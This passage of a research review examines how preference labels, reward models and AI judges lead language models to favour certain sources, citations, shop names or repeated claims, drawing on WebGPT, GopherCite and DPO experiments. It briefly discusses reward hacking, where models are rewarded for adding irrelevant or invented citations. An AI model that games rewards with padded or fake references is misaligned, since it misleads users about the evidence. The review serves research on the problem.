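Diversity is also not the same as independence. Hou and colleagues measure it as

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

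where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites one source five times scores 0, and one that cites five sources once each scores 2.3. Forty posts about the councillor, each at its own web address, would score 5.3 even though they all copy one post. A reward model that learned to value diversity in this sense would favour the forty posts over the registry.

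### What WebGPT and GopherCite asked raters to do

Developers can tell labellers to consider the quality of sources, as OpenAI did in one of the earliest projects of this kind. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with quoted references. Contractors then compared pairs of answers. Before giving an overall rating, they rated the trustworthiness of the references each answer relied on, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the answers on several criteria. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference supported it. Contractors had to consider unsupported information first when giving the overall rating, but they did not have to research the facts themselves.

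Training used only the overall rating and merged "much better" with "better". For most of the project, contractors had to complete the whole procedure in 10% of comparisons and could give only the overall rating in the rest. The researchers also trained the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The reward model's input included the title and domain name of every quoted page, so it could have learned which sites contractors trusted, but only as far as that trust affected their overall ratings.

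On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the best version of WebGPT gave true answers 75% of the time and outperformed GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues credit an incentive to prefer reliable sources, which they say came from both the Bing search engine's filtering and their instructions, but the experiment does not separate the two. WebGPT also sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources, for example when it told a user that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers write that the model did not seem to learn much of the nuance in their judgments about sources.

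They also warned that the method rewards a model for choosing references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. When OpenAI announced the project, it listed what makes a source reliable among the questions it had not settled.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which accompanied each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. To count as support, the quotation had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to mark the answer as unsupported if they knew it was false.

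Neither definition requires the page to be trustworthy. A post that gives the councillor's birthday as 12 March supports that date just as clearly as the registry entry supports 21 March. A careful rater might find the post unconvincing because of where it appeared, but the instructions mention the document's title only as a clue to whether the evidence is relevant. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite trusted its search results, which could come from any source. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions, but on TruthfulQA it sometimes chose misleading evidence, even from authoritative collections of text.

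Some developers now score citations with a formula instead of human votes. *Thomson* (2026) gives a claim 1 point if its citation fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.1 for no citation, 0.05 for an irrelevant one and 0 for one that contradicts the claim. Adding an irrelevant citation to an uncited claim therefore halves its score, whereas Search Arena's users tended to favour answers with such citations. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) checks that each cited passage exists and supports the claim. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives agreement with the evidence twice the weight of a correct answer. These formulas correct the preference for irrelevant citations, but like GopherCite's instructions, they reward support regardless of who provides it.

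### What AI judges and reward models favour

Developers often use a language model to compare answers because human judges are slow and expensive. These model judges may show *authority bias*, which *BiasScope* (2026) defines as relying too much on authoritative sources, or on phrases like "studies show", while ignoring whether the content is logical, accurate or relevant.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested how labels affect judges by swapping the labels attached to answers. The judges most preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown author. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, compared with 7 points for swapping "human" and "unknown". The judges also favoured answers labelled as recent, but rarely mentioned the dates in their written explanations. *The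 Silent Judge* (2025) found the same ranking, but its design is so similar that it adds less support than an independent test would.

Favouring an expert can be reasonable, since an accurate label of expertise is evidence about the answer, but a judge that can check the answer itself should rely on the label much less. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges evaluated the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert, and it still marked the transfer as failed. The paper also cites earlier findings that AI judges give higher scores to answers that appeal to authority, even when the prompt warns against such appeals, and lower scores to answers that express uncertainty.

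Human labellers also seem to dislike uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found a bias against uncertain wording in the human preference data it examined. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) showed that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. This matters for source trust because an honest answer often has to be uncertain. If two fairly reliable registries disagree about a birthday, an assistant should say so, but a labeller or reward model with this bias would prefer an answer that gave only one date.

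The evidence on citations is more mixed. Hou and colleagues gave their pairs of answers to four AI judges, none of which could open the cited sources. On the larger dataset, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the human researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points per standard deviation. None significantly favoured answers with more citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically as a judge, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points.

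In another test, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer and left its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or replacing the publication years with wrong ones made all four judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years reduced preference more than future years did, even though a future year is obviously impossible. Swapping the web addresses among the references, which would send a reader to the wrong page, had the smallest effect, a difference of only 2 to 4 points.

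*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows what could happen if a reward depended only on surface features of citations. Naboulsi built a simple preference model from four features, including how many citations an answer had and how plausible the authors' names looked. The model did not check whether the cited works existed. It compared pairs of answers from the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 and chose the post-trained version 86% of the time. Almost all of this preference was due to the number of citations, since 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations were ties. Naboulsi made this model for the study, so the result does not show that developers' reward models behave the same way or that rewards cause models to invent references.

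Language models may also bring habits from pretraining to labelling. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, compared the sentences that models and people selected as needing a citation. All the models except the smallest were more likely than people to select sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "Citation needed". The researchers suggest that the models learned this from Wikipedia's frequent use of the label.

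Citations can also affect a model's own answers. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that seven models made more errors overall when a claim came with a citation, whether real or invented. The prestige of the cited publication made no difference. The models became more likely to deny a true claim when it came with an invented citation, so they were not simply deferring to citations. A model that labels answers could make similar mistakes, although this study did not test models as judges.

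### Which lessons the labels could teach

Weak preferences in labels can have large effects on a tuned model. Suppose labellers choose an answer with ten references over an equally good answer with one reference 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the two answers a score difference of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. As explained earlier, the ideal tuned model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this difference multiplies the odds of the answer with ten references by about 7.4. An assistant that at first gave both kinds of answer equally often would then give the one with ten references 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but a preference with a small coefficient in Search Arena could still have a large effect on an assistant.

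The same amplification helps when labellers are right. If most of them vaguely sense that a civil registry is a better source than an anonymous account, training can turn that into a consistent preference. Labels could also teach an assistant to use current sources for current events and to avoid references that don't match its claims. From preferences like those behind Search Arena's Wikipedia result, a reward model that takes the question into account could learn that encyclopedias are a poor source for last night's football score, while one that ignores the question could learn to avoid encyclopedias altogether.

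Preference training could teach an assistant to add references whether or not they support anything, to sound certain, and to choose names that readers recognize. The assistant would then look more trustworthy without being any better at judging sources. The shopping experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that a model can come to favour a source even when the preference labels do not depend on it. Learning to notice copying from labels is harder, because a labeller has to know or check that forty posts share one origin before rewarding an answer for noticing it. Few of the procedures described here require that.

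A more basic limitation of labels based on reputation is that they can teach a model to rank sources but not how much to trust each one. Suppose every labeller knows that one agency is right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. When the two disagree, a sensible labeller who can't check the facts always chooses the first agency's answer. The labels would be the same if the second agency were right 85% of the time.

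Labels from fact-checkers contain more information. If a registry and a newspaper disagree about 100 birthdays and the registry is right in 90 cases, fact-checkers will prefer its answer 90 times. A reward model can learn from these labels that the registry is better and how often it is right when the two disagree. An assistant tuned to earn high scores could still give the registry's date nearly every time, without saying that the registry is wrong in one disagreement out of ten.

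## Can preference training make a model favour a source?

The most direct evidence comes from the shopping experiment by Song and colleagues. They first measured which sources existing models favour when searching the web for a user.

### Which sources search agents choose

The researchers gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. For each request, the model searched the live web, received up to ten results and selected those worth showing to the user. Each result had a title, a short extract and a web address. The source of a result was the website it came from.

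Models may select a website often just because its pages are better or appear higher in the list. Song and colleagues therefore compared results that met the same requirements, as judged by a language model that saw the text but not the site names or addresses. They also showed each list in every rotation, so each result appeared once in each position. They then used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to compare each website with the average one.

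Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas. For the four most common sites in each area, 110 of the 144 model-site pairs showed a statistically significant preference. At the median, models selected results from a favoured site 15 percentage points more often than those from an average site, and results from an avoided site 18 points less often. The models mostly had the same preferences. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

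These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. In another comparison, the models selected exactly one of two results, one of which met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the models chose the worse result a median of 68% of the time. They chose it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% when both sites were neutral.

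The 68% probably overstates how badly the agents served their users. The judge counted a requirement as met only if the text showed it, but a hotel whose extract does not mention breakfast may still serve it. Also, the sites that most models avoided in shopping searches included YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest and Reddit. An agent that chooses a shop that sells a product over a video about it is probably helping the user.

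Experiments that change only the source give cleaner evidence. Song and colleagues paired results that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site. They masked the site names in the text and swapped the web addresses. Depending on the model, models chose the same shopping result 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it had the favoured address, and the same academic result 9 to 21 points more often. The effect on hotels was smaller and was not statistically significant for three models. Khan and colleagues gave models three news articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected.

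### A shop that wins four times in five

To test whether preference training can make a model favour a source, Song and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT on 5,000 pairs of products. The preferred product in each pair met exactly one more requirement than the other. The researchers replaced the real shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. The names did not affect the labels, but the researchers varied how often Kelto's name appeared with the better product. Each model saw every pair in both orders and learned to answer with only the number of the better product.

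They then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs in which both products met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both names and in both positions. The results below are averages over three pairs of invented shops.

| How often the shop had the better product in training | How often the models then chose its product |
|---|---|
| No training, or 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |

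These rates make the effect look smaller than it is. Because every product appeared under both names, a model that ignored the names would choose Kelto's product exactly half the time. A rate of 75% therefore means that, on balance, the name determined the choice in half of the comparisons.

A repeat of the experiment compared Amazon with eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. Before training, the models chose Amazon's product in 54–63% of cases, and after training on balanced pairs, in 50–52%. The rate rose to 78–83% when Amazon had the better product in 80% of training pairs, and fell to 18–25% when it had the better product in 20%.

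One of these models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had been through instruction tuning but not preference training, yet it chose Amazon's product 58 to 63% of the time. This preference must have come from an earlier stage. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between equivalent software tools, found that repeated exposure to one provider in pretraining strengthened a model's bias toward that provider.

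### Why DPO learns the name

Imagine a model that sees only the two shops' names. In the 80% condition, Kelto has the better product with probability 0.8. DPO's loss depends on a margin $m$, which is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of choosing Kelto's product, compared with the reference model. The average loss is

$$L(m) = -0.8\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - 0.8$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.8$. That gives a margin of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the change in the model's log-odds:

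$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(K)}{\pi_\theta(V)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(K)}{\pi_{ref}(V)} = \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

$K$ and $V$ stand for choosing Kelto's product and Varnis's product. Song and colleagues report a $\beta$ of 0.1 for the Qwen and Llama models. At that value the log-odds rise by 13.9, which multiplies the odds by $4^{10}$, or about a million. A model that started with even odds would then choose Varnis's product only about once in a million times. With a $\beta$ of 1, it would choose Kelto's product 80% of the time. The margin is calibrated, since it corresponds to a win rate of 80%, but a small $\beta$ makes the tuned model far more certain than that.

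We can't compare this prediction directly with the observed 70 to 75%, because the experiment recorded only which answer had the higher log-probability. A model that gave Kelto's product a probability of 51% would score the same as one that gave it 99.9999%. By this measure, a model given only the names would choose Kelto's product every time. The real models chose it less often at least partly because they were also given the product descriptions. These differ even when two products meet the same requirements, and the difference may outweigh the effect of the name. Training may also have stopped before reaching the optimum.

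The description can be added to the calculation. Suppose the model can tell from the text which product is better with probability $a$, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the names. The best margin in favour of Kelto's product is then

$$m = c\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln 4$$

where $c$ is 1 if the text seems to favour Kelto's product, −1 if it seems to favour the rival, and 0 if it favours neither. If the model reads correctly 70% of the time, the text adds or subtracts only 0.85, so the model does best by following the name even against the text. If it reads correctly 95% of the time, the text counts for 2.94 and wins any disagreement. But the name still contributes $\ln 4$, and decides the choice when the text does not. Only a perfect reader has no use for the name.

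Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change this. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why for models whose scores are weighted sums of features. In these models, DPO gives weight to an irrelevant feature if it predicts the winner or tends to occur with a feature that matters. Both patterns come from the kind of data used, so adding more examples does not remove them. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recommendation systems by analysing the gradient. Each training step increases the irrelevant feature's weight as long as the feature predicts the label.

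The calculation also makes the Amazon result look less straightforward. With balanced pairs, the name contributes $\ln 1 = 0$ to the margin, which measures change from the reference model, so the optimum leaves any existing preference for Amazon unchanged. Training may have caused the drop to about 50% by making the descriptions matter much more. If Amazon's name is worth 0.2 in log-odds and the typical difference between two descriptions grows from 0.5 to 5, the name will rarely change which answer scores higher, even though it is still worth 0.2. Training may also have weakened the name's effect directly, since a real network cannot adjust its responses to names and descriptions separately. Giving the two shops identical descriptions would help distinguish these explanations.

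### When a good record is evidence

Song and colleagues describe the learned preference as a shortcut, but relying on a shop's record is not always a mistake. The record is evidence about qualities that a customer cannot see. It stops being evidence once the customer knows everything that matters about both products. In symbols, if $B$ means that a product is better, $t$ is the text and $n$ is the shop's name, then the name adds nothing when

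$$P(B \mid t, n) = P(B \mid t)$$

In the training pairs, the text alone determined which requirements each product met, so only a reader who might misread the text had a reason to look at the name. Every training pair had a better product, but the two products in each test pair were equally good. Choosing Kelto's product in the test therefore did not harm the user, although it would have lost the other shop a sale. The preference harms users when it makes the model choose the worse product, and the researchers do not report how often that happened after DPO.

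The town councillor's birthday is different because nothing in a registry entry shows whether its date is correct. If a model learned from preference pairs that the registry is usually right, that would be useful, even if the model then trusted the registry too much.

Existing models' preferences seem to partly reflect how well websites have performed. Among the 20 most common websites in each area, the ones that models favoured tended to have results that met more of the user's requirements, with correlations of 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for academic papers. These correlations do not show where the models learned their preferences.

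An experiment with missing prices helps to separate inference from habit. When neither of two listings showed a price, the models sometimes inferred the price from the shop. One user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and the model chose Walmart's listing over eBay's because of "typical Walmart pricing". Song and colleagues then added the same acceptable price to both listings. If the models had favoured a shop only because of the price they inferred, its share of choices should have fallen to about 50%.

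| Model | Favoured shop's share, no added price | Share with the same price added | Part of the excess over 50% that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.9% | 66.2% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 6% |

For the two models with 8 billion parameters, at least half of the preference seems to have been a guess about price. For the other three, most of the preference remained after the price was given. Some of the remaining preference could be reasonable, because shops also differ in delivery, returns and the risk of counterfeits. But the users had not asked about these, and a preference that barely changes when the price is given looks more like a habit.

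The researchers also tried two instructions. Telling the models that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price" changed the favoured shop's share by at most 1.3 points. If Tulu-3-8B had understood and applied this instruction, the instruction should have worked about as well as adding the price. Telling the models that the other shop usually sells cheaply lowered the share by 7 to 23 points. The models therefore responded to a new reason to choose the other shop, but did not set aside their assumptions about the favoured shop when told these were irrelevant.

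All five models in this experiment chose between real shops, and their preferences came from whatever training they had already received. Repeating the experiment with the models trained on Kelto and Varnis would show whether DPO taught them to infer missing details or simply to pick a name.

### Questions with known answers

A model can inspect what a shop offers, but it often has to take a witness's claim on trust. The labels in the shopping experiment also had nothing to do with truth, and the trained models had only 8 to 9 billion parameters. No published experiment seems to repeat the design with named sources making conflicting factual claims. Krasheninnikov et al. and Berglund et al. did vary how reliable sources were, but they trained models on text prediction rather than preferences.

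The closest replication, *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026), used multiple-choice training questions with the correct option tagged "(Reward: 5)" and the others tagged "(Reward: 0)". The "(Reward: 5)" tag acts a little like a source that vouches for an answer. Jia and Wu fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the correct answer, then moved that tag to a wrong option. The models chose the wrong option on 97 to 100% of questions about everyday knowledge. Without tags they still answered 72 to 78% correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. A nonsense tag, "Florp", worked just as well. Qwen3-8B still followed the tag 97% of the time when told to ignore it.

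Jia and Wu also trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 such questions, with the correct letter as the preferred answer and a wrong letter as the rejected one. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, that option got the highest score on 81% of questions with a $\beta$ of 0.05, and on 62% with a $\beta$ of 0.1. This fits the derivation, in which a smaller $\beta$ produces a larger shift. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the model scored option A highest on every question, so we can't tell from that result whether the tag had any effect. These scores are for the first letter the model might write. The DPO-trained models began by reasoning, and the short test ended before they gave an answer.

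The tag was always right in the DPO experiment, but the researchers varied how often it was right in ordinary fine-tuning. On science questions, Qwen3-8B followed a misplaced tag only 5% of the time if the tag had been right for half of the training questions. That tag was better than chance, but the model could answer 91% of the questions without it. On mathematics questions, the three models began to follow the tag on most questions once it was right about 88 to 94% of the time. After training with a tag that was right half the time, they answered 81 to 87% correctly on their own. The models therefore began to follow the tag on most questions at roughly the point where it became more reliable than their own answers, much as the formula with $a$ would predict. Jia and Wu suggest that the tag may be an easier rule to learn, but they did not test this.

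Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train models to check real factual claims. The models read evidence from named websites, each labelled as having high, medium, low or unknown trust, and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They earned rewards for correct verdicts, good citations and the right format. Trust was not part of the reward, but the evidence refuted every training claim that had a low-trust source.

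Swapping the high and low labels without changing the evidence changed 10.5% of Qwen3-8B's confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after it, while accuracy fell slightly, from 67.0% to 65.1%. The increase came entirely from switches to or from "not enough information", which rose from 6.3% to 12.5% of confident verdicts. Switches between "supports" and "refutes" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the effect of training was small and varied between tests.

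Su and colleagues argue that the content of the evidence should determine the verdict, and that trust labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it searches further. That rule suits the shopping experiment, where the text shows which requirements a product meets. It is less convincing for claims that the text cannot prove. In one example, the claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from ICE's own website. When the website's label changed from high to low trust, the model switched from "supports" to "not enough information". A careful reader would do the same after learning that a source was little better than a guess.

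The researchers accept that other rules are defensible, and they count outright reversals separately. Reversals are harder to justify. In the smaller model, 74% of them occurred when the evidence included high-trust sources and no low-trust ones, so the swap lowered trust in every high-trust source at once. Losing trust in the evidence for a claim is a reason to doubt the claim, but not to conclude that the evidence refutes it.

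### Preferences for names that the data barely mention

In these experiments, the source's name or label was present throughout training, but preference training can also change which names a model favours when the names hardly appear in the data. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that language models usually say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but recommend Brooks when asked for advice. To find where such differences arise, Parikh compared successive training stages of three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Each model chose from a short list that included both the well-known brand and the one models tend to recommend.

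Instruction tuning changed these choices only slightly. DPO then raised the recommended brand's share by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points respectively. Yet in 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3, Parikh found only four answers that recommended one of these brands, three preferred and one rejected, so the brands could not have become favourites by repeatedly appearing in better answers, as Kelto did.

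One possible cause is the model that labelled the data. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data, and DPO moved Tulu's choices about 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. This comparison is approximate because Parikh used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data. The timing is less certain for OLMo 3 7B, whose probabilities shifted after DPO but whose sampled answers changed only in the later reinforcement learning stage. If a labelling model's preferences can spread in this way, a developer could balance how often each source wins in the preference data and still end up with a model that favours some of them.

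## Do finished models follow reliable sources or repeated claims?

Finished models usually prefer the kinds of sources that people would trust, such as a civil registry over an anonymous account. But in the open models where researchers directly compared repetition with source quality, repeating a claim changed answers more than naming a better source did. Some newer models hardly respond to repetition, yet can still ignore a source's track record or give a source credit for impossible statistics.

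### Government agencies, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models conflicting tables attributed to four kinds of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. The models had to answer A or B.

Every model favoured a table with any named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, 11 of the 13 models ranked agencies and newspapers above individuals and accounts. The combined ranking put agencies first and newspapers second. This order held when the researchers reworded the instructions, replaced the letters with numbers or drew less attention to the sources.

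The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article's ID number, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to large numbers. Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, as Google's researchers found with gossip sites. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

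Because the sources are invented, a model can't rely on what it remembers about a particular newspaper, so its preference must come from general assumptions about newspapers. But an invented source like the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights has no track record, and a fictional person has no true date of birth. The experiment can therefore show how models rank kinds of source, but not whether they trust each kind as much as it deserves. Schuster and colleagues deliberately do not say what the right ranking would be.

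Forcing a choice has a different drawback. It reveals slight preferences that might never matter in a conversation, where an assistant could say that its sources conflict. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models still produced the same ranking. Most of them rarely used the new option, even when the prompt named no sources and offered no reason to prefer either answer. The three OLMo 2 models, for example, gave it a probability of about 1% or less.

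Naming the sources had opposite effects on two Qwen2.5 models. The 32B model's probability of declining to choose fell from 59% to 46%, as expected, but the 14B model's rose from 46% to 56%.

### Repeated text and additional sources

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against a claim from social media. They strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far each model's preference moved from its baseline, where the social media side was a single table from a single account.

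| Change to the social media side | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same account's table appears twice | 30.0 |
| A second account supplies an identical table | 33.9 |
| One table names two accounts as its sources | 6.2 |

With an extra table, all 13 models came to favour the social media claim, but they still favoured the agency when the two accounts shared one table.

The comparison separates the number of sources from the amount of text by either repeating a table under the same source or putting a second name on a single table, which adds almost no text. The models responded mainly to the amount of text. An extra table from a new account produced a shift only about four points larger than one from the same account.

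A calibrated model would ignore the repeated table, because it contains nothing new. The right shift for a second account depends on how reliable the sources are. Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time, each account is right 60% of the time, and the accounts are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the second account should lower the probability of the agency's claim from 0.86 to 0.80. By that standard, a shift of six points is about right, but shifts of 30 and 34 points are far too large. If two accounts post identical tables, one has probably copied the other, so the shift should be even smaller.

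In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, attributing one table to an agency and the competing table to a social media account changed the model's preference by 3.4 points, while repetition changed it by 33.2 points.

Source names offered some protection, since repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side named a source. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better on the one small model they tried it on. The researchers compare the models' behaviour to the illusory truth effect in people.

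All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The results are strong evidence about those models in that setting, but current assistants may behave differently.

### Real journals, shops and news outlets

A source's reputation can differ by subject, and Khan and colleagues found that models take this into account when they choose between items with identical content. When the models chose papers for a seminar, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for medical papers and 19% for computer vision papers. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

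Calibrated trust has to vary with the subject in this way, but the models' rankings did not always fit the subject. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a conference on machine translation.

The experiment shows that models adapt their rankings of sources to the subject, but it does not measure how much they trust any source. A source that seemed only slightly better than each of its rivals could win every time, so a 96% win rate does not mean that the models considered the journal 96% reliable. Both papers had the same content, so neither choice was wrong.

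GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. This gap is hard to reconcile with calibration. Some caution about handles makes sense, because an impostor can register one that looks official, but a drop almost to chance suggests that the model did not connect the handle with the organization.

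Khan and colleagues also tested whether frequency could explain the models' preferences among news outlets. In ten large collections of pretraining text, they counted the documents that mentioned an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts but ranked high. Frequency therefore does not explain these preferences, though what the documents say about each outlet might.

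Telling the models not to favour any news source did little and sometimes strengthened their existing preferences. Giving a model a specific criterion worked better. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest of several Amazon sellers 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritize price.

### Recognizing a better track record and using it

A model may be able to identify which source is more reliable and still not use that information. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested for this with 500 fictional cases and 13 models. Some of the models were newer than any used by Schuster and colleagues or Khan and colleagues.

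In one case, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00 as one of two cabinets. Two observers later disagree about where it is. The prompt includes the results of eight earlier checks on each observer, which show that one was right seven times and the other four times. In separate requests, the experimenters ask the model which observer has the better record and which cabinet the evidence supports. They then swap the two records, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again. If the observers support answers $A$ and $B$, the effect of the swap is

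$$\Delta = P(B \mid \text{B's observer is better}) - P(B \mid \text{A's observer is better})$$

where each probability is the share of cases in which the model chooses $B$.

The rule for learning from a record gives the better observer an expected reliability of 0.80 and the other 0.50. If both cabinets seemed equally likely beforehand, the better observer's claim has a 0.80 probability of being true. A model that always gives the more probable answer would show an effect of 100 points. A model that gave each answer in proportion to its probability would show an effect of 60 points. An effect of 100 points therefore shows that a model uses the record, but not whether its trust in the better observer is 0.80 or 0.99.

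The table gives results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent observations | Effect of repeating a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 17.3 |
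| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | −2.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −23.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified which observer had the better record, but swapping the records produced no net change in its answers, even when the prompt restated the exact counts. Changing the order of the paragraphs, which should not matter, shifted its choices by about 8 points.

The 99.5% figure also overstates how well the model knew the records. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B recognized the tie in only 0.3% of cases, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 99%. Calibrated trust requires knowing how good each record is, not just which one is better.

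Ignoring the swap could be reasonable if the model assigns less than a 20% chance to the binder having moved since 10:00, because the original cabinet is then the better answer whichever observer has the better record. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not count either answer as correct. But a model that answers for this reason should not change its answer merely because the prompt repeats information already given.

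In two older Qwen models, restating the relevant facts did raise the effect of the swap, from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 points in Qwen3.6-27B. The effect rose to about 65 points in both models when the researchers also organized the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence that mentioned source reliability, evidence quality, independence and timing. Both models could evidently use the records, but did not do so without a reminder. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

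GPT-5.4 recognized the better record every time but hardly used it. Instead, it responded strongly to whether two messages relayed the same observation or separate ones. When both observers had equally good records, using separate observations changed its choices by 70 points. The effect was almost as strong when the observers had been right only half the time as when they had been right seven times in eight. If the two cabinets are the only possibilities, this is a mistake, because two observers who do no better than chance provide no more evidence than one.

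GPT-6 Sol's near-zero figure may not be a flaw, because a model that used the observers' records perfectly could give the same answers with one observation or two. A single report from an observer who is right seven times in eight can be enough to make a claim the more probable answer, and reports from observers who do no better than chance add nothing, however many there are. In another test, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42 points when a second messenger relayed a separate observation instead of the same one, so it does not always ignore whether observations are independent.

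Repeating a report should have no effect, and it had almost none on GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17 points toward the repeated claim, while GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points away from it. GPT-6 Sol may have treated repetition as a warning sign, but nothing in the prompt justified this. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30 points that Schuster and colleagues found, because Zhang and colleagues told the models which observation each message came from.

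The differences between companies' models may not come entirely from training, because Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning turned off and the commercial models with their providers' settings. Qwen3.8-27B might use the track records with reasoning turned on. But the contrast between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol shows that the newest models do not all have the same failing, and that a model can use a track record fully when it has to choose.

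### Credit for impossible statistics

A source can also gain influence through the way it presents its evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave figures for the same quantity, then made its own estimate.

In one chat, an analyst estimates from 2,400 accounts that a company keeps 75% of its customers. One version of the message gives a plausible 95% confidence interval of 72 to 78%, and another gives 74.97 to 75.03%, which would require data from about 8 million accounts. A chat about advertising includes a p-value lower than the experiment's design allows. A chat about a disease includes a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

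The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

$$w = \frac{m - o}{a - o}$$

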